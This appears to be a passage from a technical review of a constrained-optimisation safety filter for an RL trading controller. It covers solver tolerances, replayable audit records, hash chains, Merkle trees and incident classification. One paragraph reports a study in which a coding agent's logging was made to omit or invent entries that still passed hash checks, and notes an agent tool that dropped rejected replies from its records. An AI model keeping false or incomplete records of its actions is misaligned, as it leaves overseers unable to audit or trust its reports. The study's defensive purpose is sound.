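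The slack penalty $\rho$ also loosens the tolerance on the dual error, because that tolerance grows with the largest coefficient in the linear part of the objective, which includes $\rho$. At a penalty of 1,000, the allowed error in the first KKT equation is about 1. With no limit active, the filter could return 49 for a proposal of 50 and the status would still be "solved". A penalty of one million raises the allowed error to about 1,000. Because a very large penalty can hide errors this way, it is better to set the penalty a few times above the largest multiplier seen in stress tests and to tighten the tolerances.

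OSQP can also polish its answer by guessing which limits are active and solving a small system of equations for them. When the guess is right, the result is highly accurate. Polishing is off by default and can fail, so the solver reports its outcome separately. By default, OSQP also uses measured running time to decide how often to adjust its internal step size. This can make a decision harder to reproduce exactly, because the same inputs can give slightly different digits on a busy machine. Zhang says that a reproducibility checklist reports the solver tolerances, but the printed checklist doesn't list any.

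The simplest alert in the scheme treats any slack above zero as an event. With default settings, a solver can return a slack of 0.01 contracts when the exact answer is zero, which would trigger a false alarm. It can also return zero slack when the trade exceeds the limit by 0.02 contracts. The alert would miss this violation, though it is too small to matter.

Recomputing each barrier's shortfall from the final, rounded trade gives a better measure than the solver's own slack. The threshold should then lie above the numerical error and below the smallest shortfall anyone would act on. Half a contract would work for the position barrier in the example, but a leverage ratio needs a much smaller threshold.

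## What to record about each decision, and how to keep the record trustworthy

A slack figure on a trader's screen is telemetry, a signal that staff watch while the system trades and may discard a minute later. Once stored, it becomes part of a log. An audit trail must also let an outsider reconstruct what happened without help from the system's builders. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes the gap between logs and audit trails in consumer lending, where a lender may have to give a customer the main reasons for an adverse decision. Most agent frameworks kept logs good enough for debugging, but none produced a record that could support such an explanation without extra software.

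The filter signals that Zhang calls "a self-contained audit trail" include neither the proposed trade nor the limits in force, so they are closer to stored telemetry.

### A test for the record

Most of what to store is the information a reviewer needs to recompute the executed action from the record alone. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a similar test for trading agents built on large language models. They ask whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records, including its inputs, its output and any human intervention. They looked for five elements in the studies they reviewed, and no study recorded more than three.

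Recomputing a decision is a stricter requirement than reconstructing it. Language models often fail to meet it. In tests that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 per cent of the time. The requirement is reasonable for Zhang's filter because its optimisation problem has at most one solution.

In case C, a desk already over its position cap bought 10 more contracts. To recompute that purchase, a reviewer needs the position, the last trade and the two limits, which together give the range of permitted trades. The reviewer also needs the slack penalty, because the filter buys 10 contracts at a penalty of 1,000 but would have bought 40 at a penalty of 10.

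The reviewer can't work out the proposed action from the result either. In case C the filter turns every proposal up to 1,010 contracts, including any sale, into a purchase of 10. A controller that proposed selling 50 to get back under the cap would have had the same executed trade as one that proposed buying 50. Without proposals in the log, the reviewer couldn't tell a controller that caused the problem from one that tried to fix it.

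*Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts what a decision depends on into what a reviewer can rerun, what requires a saved snapshot, and what cannot be replayed. A reviewer can rerun the filter's arithmetic but needs snapshots of prices, positions and limits. Nobody can rerun the trading venue's response, so the firm can only store it.

### A sample record

The table applies the test to case C. The times, version numbers and identifiers are invented.

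| Field | Case C |
|---|---|
| Step and time | Step 2,712; inputs read at 10:15:12.000, order sent at 10:15:12.015, clock error at most 1 ms |
| State inputs | Position 520; last trade +40, fully filled; hashes of the stored market data and of the controller's full input |
| Proposed action | +50 |
| Controller version | Hash of the parameter file; no random draw |
| Filter version | Code version, library versions, machine type |
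| Limits in force | Limit set 18: position cap 500, rate cap 30 |
| Filter settings | $\kappa\Delta t = 0.5$, $H = 1$, no linear cost, slack penalty 1,000 |
| Solver settings | OSQP version, tolerances, iteration limit, step-size interval |
| Solver's starting point | Trade +40, slack 0, multipliers 0 (barrier) and 10 (rate cap) |
| Signals | Solved; slack 20; multipliers 1,000 (barrier) and −960 (rate cap, lower bound) |
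| Fallback | None |
| Executed action | +10.000 before rounding, +10 sent |
| Order identifier | F-2712, with the venue's own number to follow |
| Human action | Market risk lowered the cap from 600 to 500 at 10:15:11.400; name and approval number |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. A small record can include a hash to identify a large file, such as the controller's parameters, and a reviewer can use the hash to check that the archived copy is the right one. The firm must still keep the file. Under Zhang's reproducibility checklist, every experimental output should include random seeds, software and hardware details, and a code version. A live trading desk needs to record the same details for every decision.

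The last row explains a trade that otherwise looks absurd. Ren and colleagues found records of human intervention in only a few studies, although reviewers often need to know about an approval or a changed limit more than anything else. The fallback row contains "none" because a blank could also mean that the logging code failed. Fills, gateway refusals and the slices of a split order arrive later, so the firm should store them as new records under the same order identifier instead of reopening the original record.

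With this record, a reviewer can check the trade without running OSQP. The rate cap allows +10, and the slack of 20 covers the shortfall against the barrier. The multipliers satisfy the first KKT equation, since $(10-50)+1000-960=0$, and the barrier's multiplier equals the slack penalty. These checks prove that +10 is correct, whatever machine or solver produced it.

To rerun the controller, the reviewer also needs every input the network received, in the same order and scaling, and the network's parameters. PPO, the training method Zhang builds on, produces a controller that outputs a probability distribution over trades. If the live system samples from that distribution instead of using its centre, the record must also include the sampled value.

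### Zhang's Explanation Record

When Zhang's filter changes a trade, it writes an Explanation Record. The record lists the active limits, the tightest limit with its slack or multiplier, the size of the change as measured by $H$, the business names of the rules, and a sentence filled in from a template. For case C, it would list the position cap and the rate cap, a multiplier of 1,000, and a change of 40.

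Zhang's template for a leverage cap reads "trade reduced to keep $h_{\text{lev}} \ge 0$". If the position-cap equivalent were used for case C, compliance would wrongly conclude that the filter had kept the desk within its cap, when the desk ended at 530, further over than before. Wording that implies a limit held is safe only when the slack is zero and the desk started within the limit. A better sentence for case C would be "The position cap required a sale of at least 10, the rate cap required a purchase of at least 10, and the filter bought 10."

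The Explanation Record also fails the replay test. A change of 40 could mean that the filter cut a proposal of +50 to +10 or raised a proposal of −30 to +10. The filter writes the record only when it changes a trade, so a reviewer has no record to examine for steps where it should have intervened but didn't.

Its more basic limit is that it covers only the filter, so it doesn't explain why the controller proposed buying 50 contracts. The fuller record above doesn't contain a reason either, but it lets a reviewer experiment. Ren and colleagues suggest rerunning a decision with and without a suspect news headline. Here, a reviewer could raise the position input from 520 to 560 and rerun the controller. If the proposal stayed at +50, the controller would appear to take little account of how full the book is. Such experiments reveal only how the network responds near one situation, and changing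 one input alone can create an impossible market, such as one where an index falls while every option price stays the same.

### Why a rerun may give different digits

A neural network adds up thousands of terms, and computers round after nearly every arithmetic operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, for example, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6.

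In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that outsiders could check every training step on their own hardware. They distinguish determinism, meaning the same result each time on one machine, from bitwise reproducibility, meaning the same bits on different machines. A deterministic program may not be bitwise reproducible, because chips differ in the order they add numbers, in whether they round once or twice when multiplying and adding, and in whether they treat very small numbers as zero. The same random seed also gives different draws on a processor and a graphics chip, so the team computes each draw from the seed and a position number. A trading log could store the seed and position number in a few bytes.

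Two graphics chips from the same maker can also give different results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that standard libraries choose among many multiplication routines according to the chip and the size of the problem. Server load can also affect results. *DiFR* (2025) notes that language-model servers batch requests and that the batch size can change the order of addition. A bank that ran many desks' controllers together on one chip could see the same effect. An exact rerun becomes possible when the model, software and device are all fixed and the routines don't depend on batch size. The cheapest precaution is therefore to keep a spare machine of the same type as the live one for replays.

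A solver's result can also depend on time. IBM says its CPLEX solver should give the same solution for the same data, settings and computing environment, except in runs with a finite time limit, because measured time varies. Gurobi's *WorkLimit* setting avoids this by limiting computational work instead of seconds, so a run on the same hardware with the same settings always stops at the same point. A desk still needs a deadline, since a late hedge may be useless. It can log how many iterations the solver completed by the deadline, so that a replay can stop after the same number.

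Default settings can differ too. OSQP lists its time-based step-size adjustment as the default, whereas RDocumentation's *osqpSettings* gives a fixed interval of 50 iterations for version 1.0.0 of the R interface. A log that recorded only "default settings" could describe two different runs. The starting point also matters. Zhang's filter starts each solve from the previous trade and multipliers, so a reviewer without those values would have to replay the whole day from the open to recover them.

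Most of these differences disappear when the filter rounds to whole contracts. In case C, a rerun that returned 10.0003 would still produce an order for 10. But at a position of 459, the barrier allows 20.5 contracts. If the code rounds to the nearest whole number, 20.4999 becomes 20 and 20.5001 becomes 21. The reviewer should compare the unrounded answers within a set tolerance, then apply the rounding rule to the stored answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says more generally that a replay result should specify which conditions someone repeated and what they compared.

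### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A replay is of little use if somebody could have edited the record beforehand. Append-only storage lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. It protects the log from ordinary users, though perhaps not from an administrator who can switch the protection off. Ren and colleagues note that US broker-dealer rules accept either write-once storage or an audit trail that can recreate the originals of altered records.

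A hash chain makes edits visible. Each record $r_i$ gets a hash computed from its own contents and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data and $H$ is a hash function. The usual choice is SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

To illustrate the steps with a toy function, let $h_i$ be the remainder when $7h_{i-1}+r_i$ is divided by 97, starting from $h_0=1$. The three records are the purchase of 40 at step 2,711, the new cap of 500, and the purchase of 10 in case C.

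1. $7\times 1+40=47$, so $h_1=47$.
2. $7\times 47+500=829$, which leaves a remainder of 53, so $h_2=53$.
3. $7\times 53+10=381$, which leaves a remainder of 90, so $h_3=90$.

Suppose that someone at the firm wants to hide the change in the cap, and that an outsider receives the latest hash after the final entry. The table shows several ways of hiding the change.

| What happened | Records | Stored hashes | Does the chain verify? | Does the outsider's copy match? |
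|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40, 500, 10 | 47, 53, 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Later edit, old hashes kept | 40, 600, 10 | 47, 53, 90 | No, it breaks at record 2 | Yes |
| Later edit, hashes recomputed | 40, 600, 10 | 47, 56, 14 | Yes | No, the outsider holds 90 |
| Last record deleted later | 40, 500 | 47, 53 | Yes | No, the outsider holds 90 |
| Cap change never logged | 40, 10 | 47, 48 | Yes | Yes, the outsider received 48 |
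| False cap logged from the start | 40, 600, 10 | 47, 56, 14 | Yes | Yes, the outsider received 14 |

The toy function is useless for security because changing 500 to 597 would leave every hash unchanged. SHA-256 removes that weakness, but the last two rows of the table would look the same with it.

Papers on published systems acknowledge the problem in the middle rows. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising AI agents' actions, stores a sequence number, the previous hash and a SHA-256 hash in each row. It can report where a chain breaks, but it cannot detect that a privileged user has rewritten the whole table unless someone outside holds an earlier hash. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for portfolio-managing agents, hash-chains each round's inputs and decision and states the same limit. *PerceptFence* (2026) notes that its chain check accepts an empty log or one with its end cut off.

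The more often the firm hands the latest hash to an outsider, the fewer records an insider can rewrite undetected. If the firm does so only at the close, an insider has until then to rewrite the morning's records. At one decision a second and one handover a minute, at most about 60 decisions are exposed at any time. The outsider could be an external auditor or a time-stamping service. A public blockchain would also work, but the firm gains little from one if it already has an auditor willing to store a 32-byte hash.

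To check one record in a chain, a verifier has to work through many others. A Merkle tree avoids that. For the same three records:

1. Hash each record separately to get $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$.
2. Hash the first pair together: $P = H(L_1 \,\|\, L_2)$.
3. Hash the result with the remaining record: $R = H(P \,\|\, L_3)$.

The firm gives the root, $R$, to the outsider. To prove later that the case C record was in the log, the firm sends the record and $P$. The outsider hashes the record to get $L_3$, combines it with $P$ and compares the result with $R$. The firm does not have to send the other two records. For a day of 23,400 records, such a proof needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. A similar short proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing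 it.

Linked hashes and Merkle-tree logs are not new. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and Merkle-tree logs already protect the certificates that web browsers rely on.

### Entries that are false or missing

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a hash chain helps when the program that writes the log is at fault. They made a coding agent's software falsify its own records in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half and inventing a sentence in the rest. All 28 falsified records still passed the hash-chain check. Careful reading also helped little. In a separate test, groups of three people flagged 37 per cent of altered records as altered, and 10 per cent of clean ones.

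A second log, kept outside the agent's software, worked far better. Dai and colleagues compared the two logs in both directions, which caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, had left rejected replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, even though it was run exactly as released and nobody had tampered with it. The study tested coding agents, but a trading filter that writes its own log has the same weakness.

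Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that the weakness is unavoidable. Applied to a trading desk, the proof compares two histories. In one, every order passed through the filter. In the other, one extra order bypassed the filter and left no entry. The filter's log is identical in both, so any check that reads only this log must give the same verdict and cannot soundly confirm that every order passed through, even if the log is signed. *Mandato* (2026), a similar system, says an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. By Zhao's argument, this can hold only for records that entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is more careful and lists completeness as a non-goal.

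Trading firms are better placed than most users of AI agents to check their logs, because the venue keeps its own record of every order it receives. The firm can match that record against the filter's log. If an order at the venue has no entry in the log, either the log lost a record or the order bypassed the filter. An entry with no order at the venue may mean that the gateway refused the order, a message went missing or the entry is false. The firm can find discrepancies this way, but can seldom tell from matching alone which explanation is right.

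*AStockArena* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, compares the net quantity in an agent's successful trade reports with the change in its account. This is a useful daily check, but it would overlook a missing purchase of 10 and a missing sale of 10 because they cancel out, whereas order-by-order matching would find both.

A replay can miss a fill that was recorded incorrectly. If the venue filled only 8 of the 10 contracts in case C but the firm's log recorded 10, the filter would start the next step from 530 instead of 528. If the controller again proposed buying 50, the filter would sell 15, although the true position required selling only 14. A replay would reproduce the sale of 15, which would confirm the calculation, but only the broker's or venue's figures could expose the error in the recorded fill.

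The venue has no record of proposals, limits or steps on which the filter sent no order. The system in which the market risk team sets limits can keep a separate log of them. The controller and the filter can run as separate programs under separate accounts, each with its own log of proposals. Counting records also helps reveal missing ones, since a 6.5-hour day at one decision a second should produce 23,400.

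### Clocks

Matching logs from different machines depends on their clocks. In the example, the filter read its inputs for the purchase of 40 at 10:15:11.000, and the limit system stamped the lower cap at 10:15:11.400. The order matters because the desk held 480 contracts before the purchase, so under the new cap of 500 the barrier would have allowed it to buy only 10.

If two machines log events 0.4 seconds apart and each clock may be wrong by up to a quarter of a second, the order of the events is uncertain because the clocks could differ by half a second. The order is certain only when the gap between the timestamps exceeds the sum of the two possible errors, as it would here if each clock were accurate to within one millisecond. At 10,000 decisions a second, steps are 0.1 milliseconds apart, so each clock's error would have to be below 0.05 milliseconds to order neighbouring steps on different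 machines.

A timestamp should therefore come with an estimate of its error, as in the sample record. Storing the number of the limit set also helps, because reviewers can then tell which cap the filter used without relying on a clock. They still need the clocks to judge whether the filter should have received the new cap sooner.

The venue's timestamps offer a rough check on the firm's clock. If the firm sent an order at 10:15:12.015 and received the acknowledgement at 10:15:12.025, the venue must have received the order between those times. A venue stamp of 10:15:12.040 would mean the two clocks disagree by at least 15 milliseconds. *Mandato* and *NovaFabric* also use trusted timestamps, in which an outside service signs a hash together with the time. This prevents anyone from backdating a record, but it proves only that the record existed by the signed time, not that the event happened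 when the record says it did.

### Storage, speed and secrecy

For a desk that makes one decision per second, storage is too cheap to justify leaving anything out of the record. If the controller takes 500 inputs of 8 bytes each and the other fields take 2 kilobytes, each record takes 6 kilobytes. A compact version that points to shared copies of the market data, limits and settings might take 500 bytes.

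| | One decision a second | 10,000 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a 6.5-hour day | 23,400 | 234 million |
| Full records, per day | 140 MB | 1.4 TB |
| Full records, per year of 252 trading days | 35 GB | 354 TB |
| Compact records, per day | 11.7 MB | 117 GB |
| Compact records, per year | 2.9 GB | 29 TB |
| One 32-byte hash per record, per day | 0.75 MB | 7.5 GB |

A year of full records for the slower desk would fit on a memory stick. The faster system would produce hundreds of terabytes a year, so its owner has reason to reduce storage. The compact figures exclude the shared market data, which many firms store anyway.

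Sampling is a poor way to reduce the size of the log. If the firm keeps one step in a hundred at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of recording an error that lasts one step, and about a 10 per cent chance of recording any part of one that lasts ten. Keeping only the steps with an intervention or nonzero slack would miss errors that the filter doesn't detect, such as the earlier example of a trade at 118 per cent of its rate cap with zero slack.

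A fast system should keep a compact record of every step and hold the full records in a temporary buffer, which it saves permanently when an alert fires. Ten minutes of full records at 10,000 a second take up about 36 gigabytes. The system should also save a random sample of ordinary steps, so that reviewers can look for faults that trigger no alert.

Writing the log also takes time. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims for less than a millisecond per event, which is negligible for a desk that decides once a second. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a second has only 0.1 milliseconds for each, so it would have to write the log in the background. A crash could then destroy the last entries, which an investigator would want most. A sensible compromise is to save the inputs and the proposal before sending the order and compute the hashes afterwards. One Merkle root a second would cover all 10,000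 records.

A complete log is also sensitive, because a competitor who obtained it could learn the desk's positions and, with enough inputs and proposals, train a copy of the controller. Merkle proofs let the firm show an outsider one record without revealing the rest. *Mandato* keeps sensitive values out of the log by storing hash commitments, codes that let the firm reveal a value later and prove that it hasn't changed. The firm should combine each value with a random number before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could work out a position between −1,000 and 1,000 by hashing all 2,001 possible values and looking for a match.

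*aiAuthZ* handles old data by erasing the encrypted contents and keeping the hashes, so the chain still verifies. That suits personal data, but it makes replay impossible. The chain would still prove that the desk made a decision at step 2,712, but nobody could recompute the purchase of 10 contracts. The firm should therefore keep the contents for as long as anyone might need to review the trade.

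## Which events count as incidents

A desk that makes one decision a second writes 23,400 records in a trading day, and its staff can investigate only a few of them. The firm therefore needs a rule that defines which events are incidents, meaning events that someone must escalate and review. The rule is hard to write because the records mix six kinds of event that often occur together but can occur separately.

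### Six events that can occur separately

The examples below use the earlier settings. The position cap is 500 unless stated otherwise, one trade may use at most half of the remaining room, and each trade may differ from the last by at most 30 contracts. The slack penalty is high and there is no cost term.

| Event | Meaning | An example without the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A limit makes the filter change the proposed trade | The desk holds 460. The controller proposes buying 30 and the filter cuts this to 20. The full trade would have left the desk at 490, still under its cap. |
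| Near miss | Nothing bad happened, but it easily could have | A stale feed shows a position of 400 when the desk holds 480. The filter passes a purchase of 50, and the gateway, which has the right position, refuses it. |
| Relaxed constraint | The optimiser uses slack | The desk has just bought 40 and holds 484 when the cap falls from 600 to 500. The barrier allows a purchase of at most 8, but the rate cap requires at least 10. The controller proposes 10, and the filter passes it with 2 contracts of slack. |
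| Breach | The desk is over a real limit | The desk holds 480 when the cap falls to 450. The barrier requires a sale of at least 15. The controller proposes selling 20, the filter passes this with zero slack, and the desk still holds 460. |
| Solver failure | The solver returns no valid answer | The desk holds 300 in a quiet market. The solver runs out of time and the fallback skips one small trade. |
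| Financial loss | The book loses money | Every limit holds and every trade passes unchanged, but implied volatility jumps. The options the desk sold rise in price, and futures can't offset that. |

In the near-miss and breach examples, the solver's status is "solved", the slack is zero and the trade is unchanged, so an alert based on solver signals would not fire. The firm would find the near miss by comparing the filter's log with the gateway's refusals, and the breach by recomputing each limit from the actual position.

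Safety checks in other fields can also fail when a system is wrong about the current state. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for AI-run laboratories, describes a synthesis that made an unwanted by-product along with the intended product. The two had the same mass-to-charge ratio, so the mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, and the system carried on to the next reaction. The error spoiled the experiment and injured no one, but the same error could have led to an unsafe step.

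### Where a near miss begins

The near miss is the hardest of the six to define. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include harm that could have happened. The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reserves "incident" for events that cause a loss. It defines a near miss as an unplanned event that did not cause a loss but could have "under different conditions". That definition has no obvious limit, since almost any trade could cause a loss if conditions were different enough.

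Chemical plants use a tighter definition. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the chemical safety industry body CCPS, requires a near miss to have had a reasonable potential to escalate and threaten serious harm. But the guide also counts every demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve opening, whether or not the system worked. Under that rule, every intervention by a trading filter would be a near miss. The rule suits a plant because a relief valve should rarely open, whereas a filter may trim trades all day in normal operation.

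Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with cockpit systems that issue instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. In 2008 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, proposed that operators report some of these instructions. The rule in the Federal Register (2010) covered instructions that a pilot had to follow to avert a substantial risk of collision, for aircraft flying on an instrument flight plan. It also covered every instruction in class A airspace, whatever the risk. After several years of reports, the NTSB decided it no longer needed the second group and stopped requiring those reports.

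A trading firm could use the same test and count an intervention as a near miss only if the original trade would have created a substantial risk of a breach. The intervention in the table would not qualify, but Case A would, because buying the proposed 50 contracts would have taken the desk from 460 to 510.

That test doesn't show how close the desk came to a breach. For aviation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) scores "the safety risk of an occurrence and not its actual outcome". An assessor gives the worst likely accident a letter, then adds up the weights of the barrier that stopped the accident and any later barriers that would still have worked. The total converts to a digit from 0, where the accident happened, to 9.

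Suppose two airliners with more than 100 passengers each come too close. A collision would score X, the highest letter. If a warning system (weight 3) prevented it, and late recovery and last-ditch protections (weight 1 each) were still available, the total is 5 and the score is X3, an elevated risk. If late recovery prevented it and only the last-ditch protections were still available, the total is 2 and the score is X1, a high risk. When adding up many events, the regulation counts an X1 as a hundred times an X3.

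In trading, this method distinguishes two events that both ended without harm. In case A, the filter stopped the excessive trade, and a gateway with a position check would have been the next barrier. In the stale-feed example, the filter had already failed, and the gateway may have been the last barrier. The second event was closer to a breach, although the filter intervened only in the first.

An event with a low score can still be useful evidence. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI planner that proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The system rejected the command because a simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300°C, and the planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The first command never reached the equipment, but it showed the kind of command the planner could issue. *Safe-SDL* recommends studying near misses because they share causes with real incidents.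 *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the Basel II banking rules on operational risk also treat near-miss data as an input to risk management.

### Tail-Safe's three levels

Zhang sorts events mainly by what the filter reports:

| Level | Condition | Owners | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, soft intercept | The final trade differs from the proposal and slack is zero | Trader and market risk | Log the event, keep trading and monitor which limits are most often the tightest |
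| S2, hard intercept | Slack is positive, or the trade repeatedly reaches the rate cap | Model risk management and compliance | Apply a penalty, partly freeze trading, review the limits and find the root cause within one day |
| S3, solver failure | The status is not optimal, or the solver times out | Operations and model risk management | Switch to a backup, revert to the "QP-only" baseline, find the root cause within four hours and write a post-mortem |

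The scheme names owners for every level and sets review deadlines for S2 and S3, which is worth copying. Its weakness is that its conditions cover only three of the six examples above. The intervention is an S1, the relaxed constraint an S2 and the solver failure an S3. The near miss, the breach and the loss have no level, so a desk could exceed its position cap without anyone having to review the breach.

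S1 has the opposite problem, because nearly all of the day's 23,400 steps would be S1 events. The linear trading cost shifts trades even when no limit is active. These events need only a log entry, so they would not halt trading, but they would make the real interventions hard to find. The prescribed response, monitoring the tightest limits, also makes no sense when no limit is active.

S2 combines two different events. Positive slack means that the optimiser relaxed a limit, whereas a trade at the rate cap with zero slack means that the filter enforced one, as it does in every ordinary intervention. After a sharp market move, a sound hedge may reach its rate cap for several steps in a row, and Zhang doesn't define how many count as "repeated". The penalty is also a poor live response because, in Zhang's design, it lowers the reward during training and so can't affect a controller whose parameters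 are fixed.

S3 conflicts with Zhang's own dashboard, which raises an alarm only when more than 0.1 per cent of solves are non-optimal. At one decision a second, that is about 23 failures per trading day. The dashboard would show no alarm even while the incident rules required a new root-cause analysis about every 17 minutes, each due within four hours. Staff who receive that many urgent cases learn to close them without looking, and ignored warnings of this kind contributed to Citigroup's 2022 trading error.

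Grouping related events would remove much of the conflict. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, under which firms add together incidents that share a root cause. If two limits conflict for 20 seconds, the 20 solver failures in the log are one problem for the firm to investigate.

When no trade satisfies the limits, the prescribed switch to a baseline may not help either. Whether a valid trade exists depends on the limits, the current state and the previous trade, not on what the controller proposes, so a baseline with the same limits will also have no solution at that step. The switch can help at later steps, or when the learned controller itself has malfunctioned.

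### The automatic triggers

Zhang adds four rules that change the system's settings or trades while it runs:

| Trigger | Fires when | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Slack is positive for a set number of steps in a row, from one to three | Shrink the trade by a set factor and alert model risk management; freeze trade size if it happens again |
| Rate saturation | The 95th percentile of rate utilisation is above 0.95 over ten minutes | Tighten the rate cap and stagger orders |
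| Gate | Fewer than 85 per cent of trades pass the sign gate during the day | Raise the gate's threshold and review the signals; switch to the baseline if this doesn't resolve it |
| Policy drift | The 95th percentile of a measure of change in the controller stays above its limit for five training updates | Penalise change more heavily and slow the shift towards extreme losses in training |

The policy-drift trigger should reduce drift because it leads to a heavier penalty on change, but it applies only while the controller is still learning. The other three triggers can make matters worse.

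**Slack.** Suppose a desk holds 610 contracts and made no trade at the last step. Its position cap then falls from 700 to 500. The barrier requires a sale of 55, but the rate cap allows only 30, so the filter sells 30 and records 25 contracts of slack. At the next step the desk holds 580 and the barrier requires a sale of 40, which the rate cap now allows. If the trigger halves the filter's trade, the desk sells only 20 and ends at 560 instead of 540. Zhang does not specify whether the reduction applies to the filter's final trade or the controller's proposed trade. If the controller proposed buying 50, halving the proposal would change nothing, because the filter would sell 40 either way. A freeze on trade size could be even worse if it prevented the desk from reducing its position. A safer rule would block only trades that increase the excess.

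At one decision a second, the **rate saturation** trigger fires when more than about 30 of the last 600 trades used over 95 per cent of the rate cap. In case C the last trade was +40. If the trigger had already cut the rate cap from 30 to 20, the filter would have had to buy at least 20 instead of 10. The slack would have risen from 20 to 30, and the desk would have ended at 540 instead of 530.

Each firing of the trigger also makes another more likely. A change of 20 contracts uses two-thirds of a rate cap of 30 but all of a cap of 20, so tightening the cap makes saturation more likely. Zhang elsewhere calls the reduction "temporary", but the trigger includes no rule for ending it. If it cut the cap by a third each time, three firings would take it from 30 to about 8.9. In Case A, the desk holds 480 after buying 20, so at the next step the barrier would allow a purchase of at most 10, while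 the reduced rate cap would require at least 11.1. The trigger would have created this conflict between the limits.

Zhang supports tightening with a theorem that, under certain conditions, some smaller band and rate cap leave the next problem solvable with zero slack. One condition is that the current trade leaves spare room under the rate cap, so the theorem doesn't apply to a fully saturated trade.

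The theorem also offers no assurance in the conditions where the trigger is most likely to fire. Its proof relies on repeating the last trade to show that a permitted trade exists at the next step. A repeated trade satisfies any rate cap because the change is zero, but it may not satisfy the barrier. After case A, buying another 20 would exceed the barrier's limit of 10. The proof avoids this by also assuming enough spare margin in the barrier condition, but case A has none because the barrier is active.

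There is still a reasonable case for a lower rate cap. Zhang says the cap is meant to prevent whipsaw, where a controller keeps reversing large trades and pays costs each time. Tightening the cap could save money if saturation comes from such reversals and the desk is far from its other limits, but the trigger doesn't check for either condition.

Suppose the firm applies the gate to proposals, with one signal that favours buying and a threshold of 5 contracts. Of four proposals to buy 4, 6, 8 and 10 contracts, three pass, which is below the 85 per cent target. If the trigger raises the threshold to 7, only two pass. Because the gate also rules out doing nothing, the new threshold would force the filter to buy at least 7 contracts at every step. In the troubleshooting notes, Zhang recommends instead lowering the threshold when the gate blocks too much.

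These failures all occur because each of the three triggers changes a trade or a limit without checking whether the remaining limits can still be met. A firm should therefore test every automatic response for conflicts like the one in case C before deploying it.

### Grading by signal or by consequence

Zhang's levels depend on the solver's signals. A firm could instead grade events by the harm they cause, as CCPS does for serious plant accidents. Its guide assigns 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories. A fire that causes between $100,000 and $1 million of direct damage scores 1 point in the cost category, while one that causes $100 million or more scores 27. The other four categories cover deaths, evacuations, chemical releases and environmental damage.

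Solver signals arrive with every decision, and a program can act on them before the next trade, whereas the full cost of a bad position may take hours to emerge. They also depend less on luck. In case C, the desk ends 30 contracts over its cap. If the price then moves by $1,000 per contract, the excess earns or loses $30,000, depending on the direction. The fault in the limits is the same either way, but a scheme based on losses would investigate it only if the desk lost money.

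On the other hand, a consequence such as an excess of 30 contracts means the same thing whatever software the firm uses. A slack total of 20, however, went with a breach in case C but not in case B, and switching to a squared slack penalty would turn many harmless interventions into S2 events. Compliance staff and senior managers can also judge an excess position without knowing what a multiplier is.

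A firm should use signals to raise an alert and consequences to decide how serious it is. Potential consequences should count as well as actual ones. CCPS gives the same advice for near misses, and the European aviation score is based only on potential outcomes. The drawback is that reviewers have to judge what the worst likely outcome was and may disagree, though recording which barriers remained gives them something specific to discuss.

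### A classification by cause, size, duration and consequence

Events could be classified by their cause, size, duration and consequence. The cause is the fault or change that started the event. The size is how far the event exceeded each real limit, measured in that limit's units. Duration covers how long the excess lasted and whether the cause is still present. Consequence includes the actual harm and the worst likely harm, given the barriers that remained.

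An event would count as an incident if the desk exceeded a real limit by more than numerical error, if a control did not work as intended, or if only one barrier prevented a breach. Everything else would stay in the log for routine analysis. Nobody has tested this proposal on a trading desk, and each firm would have to set its own thresholds.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The controller proposed more than the barrier allowed | Someone set the slack penalty too low | A lower cap during rapid buying put two limits in conflict |
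| Size | Nothing over the cap | Nothing over the cap; 20 contracts beyond the barrier condition | 30 contracts over the cap at the peak |
| Duration | One step | Until someone corrects the penalty | Just under six seconds over the cap |
| Actual consequence | None | None | A breach, plus any gain or loss on the excess |
| Worst likely consequence | A small breach if the filter and the gateway both failed | A breach at the next step | A larger breach if the cap falls further next time |
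| Result | Log only | Incident; correct the setting at once | Incident; review within a day |

Zhang's scheme puts cases B and C at the same level, but case B needs the faster response even though it breached nothing. The desk holds 500 contracts after buying 40. If the controller proposes buying 50 again, the filter will allow 40 more because the penalty is low, which takes the desk to 540. CCPS lists loading the wrong software configuration into a plant's control system, which is a close parallel, as a near miss.

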